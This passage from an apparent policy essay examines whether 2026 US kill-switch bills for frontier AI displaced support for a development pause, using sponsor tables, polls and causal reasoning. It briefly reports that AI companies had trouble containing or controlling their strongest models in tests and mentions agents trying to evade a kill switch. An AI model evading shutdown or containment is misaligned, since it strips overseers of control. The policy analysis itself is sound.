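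An advocacy group is unlikely to give up its main cause, so its persistence is weak evidence of what legislators or moderately worried voters think. The views of AI company staff are better evidence, because staff know more than most people about how well the switches work. Axios reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at both companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Those models are far more powerful than the public ones, and both companies have had trouble containing or controlling them in tests.

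Some of these employees think the companies can fix the problem, while others want training to stop. Months of work on shutdown systems had not generally reassured the people closest to that work. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back.

This is evidence against the idea that every off-switch will make people complacent, but it is weaker evidence about a switch that works. If containment had succeeded in every test, the same employees might have been much more relaxed, perhaps with good reason.

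### Opponents with other reasons

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if their unreleased models frightened them. He wrote that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was for them to "agree not to build it". But according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, he refused to support either an official approval process for new models or the antitrust waiver, which he said would let the companies "form a cartel".

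If anything displaced a mandatory slowdown in Sacks's thinking, it was product liability rather than a kill switch. He argued that the companies already had a strong reason to be careful, because they would face enormous claims if one of their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Liability is a familiar answer to moral hazard, but it works less well when a disaster costs more than the company is worth, as in the example of the judgment-proof company.

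Vice President JD Vance distrusted the AI companies' motives, saying it felt "a little bit weird" that they were begging for regulation and comparing this to a Trojan horse. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them. Neither argument depends on AI being easy to switch off. Huang dismissed the risks as overblown, and House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, wanted Trump to bring everybody together at the White House instead of having Congress take the lead.

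Others resisted the switch itself. Paul said Congress needed more facts before writing rules for the whole economy, and asked whether every search engine or drug-prescription tool would need a shutdown mechanism. The British government also turned down calls for a kill switch, according to Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. The title refers to the objection that American systems would overwhelm Britain anyway. That objection applies at least as strongly to a pause in Britain alone, so someone persuaded by it would probably reject both the switch and the pause.

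The opposition therefore looks much as it did in California in 2024. People who disliked strict AI rules mostly disliked shutdown rules too, and they had arguments they could keep making however the technology changed.

### Who sponsored the bills

| Proposal | Lead sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Require shutdown systems and let the government order their use |
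| AI Emergency Button Act | John Kennedy (Republican) | Require developers to install a shutdown capability |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Mike Lawler (Republican), Josh Gottheimer (Democrat) | Set standards for tracking AI agents and revoking their access |
| House audit bill | Six members from both parties | Require independent security audits of the most powerful models |
| Superintelligence ban and pause | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) | Ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced development |

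None of the lead sponsors of the two kill-switch bills in the table also leads the pause bill. If people who had wanted a pause were coming to favor a kill switch instead, some of the pause bill's sponsors might have moved to the kill-switch bills. But the two groups seem to have been different from the beginning. Republicans helped lead both kill-switch bills, while the pause bill's two sponsors come from the left.

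Some displacement could still have occurred. Lawler, Moran and Kennedy might have been open to a delay if no milder bill had existed. Kennedy is the most plausible of the three because he was clearly frightened, warning the Senate that a model could become "the Terminator".

By his account, however, he offered a kill switch because stricter rules had no chance. He complained that members of Congress would not get off their "ice-cold lazy butts" and agree on a broader law. Weak support for stricter rules would produce the same pattern as crowding-out, with plenty of shutdown bills and few votes for a pause, even if the kill switch reassured nobody.

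There is somewhat better evidence that kill-switch bills took up attention. On the weekend of the slowdown call, Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said Congress should "take decisive action now", and his caucus planned to discuss the Kill Switch Act the following Tuesday. The first concrete item on the Democrats' agenda was a shutdown bill, although the company heads had asked for a slower pace. By that Tuesday, Hall was describing experts who were considering an emergency stop "amid renewed calls to slow frontier AI".

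After the November elections, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI hoped that the new Congress would advance "common sense safeguards". He named the Kill Switch Act and a bill on reporting AI incidents, but not a pause in AI development.

Jeffries had an obvious practical reason for his choice, since the Kill Switch Act was already written and had a Republican co-sponsor, whereas nobody had turned the companies' request into a bipartisan bill. Other proposals also received attention. In September senators were negotiating a "duty of care" bill, which would oblige developers to avoid catastrophic risks and let federal authorities seek court orders against dangerous models, which could delay a release. Sanders and Casar introduced their pause despite the attention to kill switches.

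The slowdown came up again at Trump's lunch with AI executives on 29 September, though perhaps only briefly. In the session with reporters afterwards, Trump spoke for about 18 minutes and Amodei for 36 seconds, according to Roll Call's *Press Gaggle* (2026).

### What the polls can show

A good test of whether kill-switch proposals have displaced voters' support for a slowdown would compare answers to the same questions before and after the July breach and the bill that followed it. The available polls used different questions and surveyed different groups.

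| Date (2026) | Pollster and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | AI Policy Institute, 1,007 likely voters | Should the most powerful AI have a guaranteed off-switch? | 86% agreed |
| June | The same voters | A temporary ban on more powerful systems, or no regulation? | 63% chose the ban, 17% no regulation |
| June | The same voters | A temporary ban, or mandatory safety standards? | 21% chose the ban, 66% the standards |
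| September | Politico, US adults | Is there at least a moderate risk that AI will "someday destroy humanity"? | Six in ten said yes |
| September | The same adults | Should AI development be paused? | Half said yes |
| Shortly before the November elections | Alliance for Secure AI, voters | Do you want candidates who support AI safety? | 81% did |

Politico's results come from Frazier, and the questions in the table are paraphrases. The June and September results can't show whether the Kill Switch Act reduced support for a slowdown, because the June voters had to choose between two policies and their answers depended heavily on the alternative. In June, 21% preferred a ban to safety standards, but 63% chose a ban over a different policy. Compared with the half who wanted a pause in September, the 63% figure implies that support fell 13 points after the Act appeared, while the 21% figure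 implies that it rose 29 points.

The polls suggest that many people want both measures. If 86% of the September respondents also favoured an off-switch, at least 36% of respondents would have wanted both, which is nearly three-quarters of those who supported a pause. Because the two groups overlap so much, a switch that reassured even some of its supporters could affect a large part of the support for a pause. It could also have no effect, since people who hold both views evidently see no conflict between them.

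Experts were also very worried. Semafor reported on an MIT survey of 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe before 2030. A catastrophe meant a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or civilisation-scale harm. The result doesn't distinguish risks that an off-switch could stop from those it couldn't.

If the AI Policy Institute repeated its June questions with another thousand voters, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting a six-point shift in support for a ban. It should also ask how well people think a kill switch would work. If support for a ban fell mostly among those who had become more confident in the switch, that would be evidence that kill switches were displacing support for a ban, although people who want to avoid a ban might also persuade themselves that a switch would work.

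### Why the order of events can't show the cause

Calls for a slowdown grew stronger after kill switches entered the debate. Trump made his remark in April, Lieu and Moran introduced their bill in July, and the company heads didn't endorse a slower pace until September. If kill-switch proposals strongly suppressed calls for a slowdown, one might expect those calls to have weakened.

Displacement is hard to detect because the same incidents raised demand for both kill-switch bills and a slowdown. The Hugging Face breach prompted the Kill Switch Act, and Amodei also cited the breach as a reason for pacing. Coxon's resignation and warnings from other researchers put AI risk in the news the week Altman discussed slowing down, and Kennedy tried to pass his bill days later. In November, a series of technology outages renewed concern about AI, although the government found neither a link between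 the outages nor a cyberattack.

Suppose 70% of voters support a kill switch and 40% support a pause. A frightening incident raises support for each by 15 points, to 85% and 55%. A kill-switch bill then reassures some people, which lowers support for the pause to 50%. An observer who compares only the first and last figures sees that support for both measures rose and concludes that they help each other, even though the bill reversed a third of the pause's gain.

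If support for a pause falls over the next few months without another serious incident, it may be because people have forgotten the last one. A critic of off-switches could then blame the kill-switch bill for a decline that would have happened without it.

It is also difficult to treat 2026 as a test because most of the debate concerned a switch that Congress might require, and few people had reason to think that one already worked. Hinton said publicly that a kill switch would fail in the long run, and Frazier calls it "dangerously unclear" who would use one, on what and when. Salesforce did sell a product called Agent Kill Switch, which blocks the credentials that an agent needs, and Axios quotes the company's assurance that the order "holds, even if the agent tries to evade it". But businesses use that product to control their own agents, so it probably did little for public confidence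 in controlling frontier models.

The events of 2026 give little support to the claim that proposing kill switches ends demand for a slowdown, but they don't show what a trusted switch would do. A credible switch might have a stronger effect than a proposed one, because voters would have far more reason to relax after several years of successful drills under a shutdown law than they had in September 2026.

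State laws could eventually provide a better test. If some states adopted shutdown requirements earlier than others, researchers could compare how support for a pause changed in each, as Cohen and Einav did with seat-belt laws. They would have to check that the early states weren't just the ones where voters most feared AI. Voters in other states would also hear about the laws through national news, and the comparison would miss any effect this had on them.

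The next Congress may offer evidence sooner. If the Democrats bring the Kill Switch Act to a vote in 2027, somebody could propose an amendment that adds a temporary pause. If a member who had backed Sanders and Casar's bill voted against the amendment, saying that the switch was enough, that would be clear evidence of crowding-out, but a vote against it to protect the Kill Switch Act from Trump's veto would not be.
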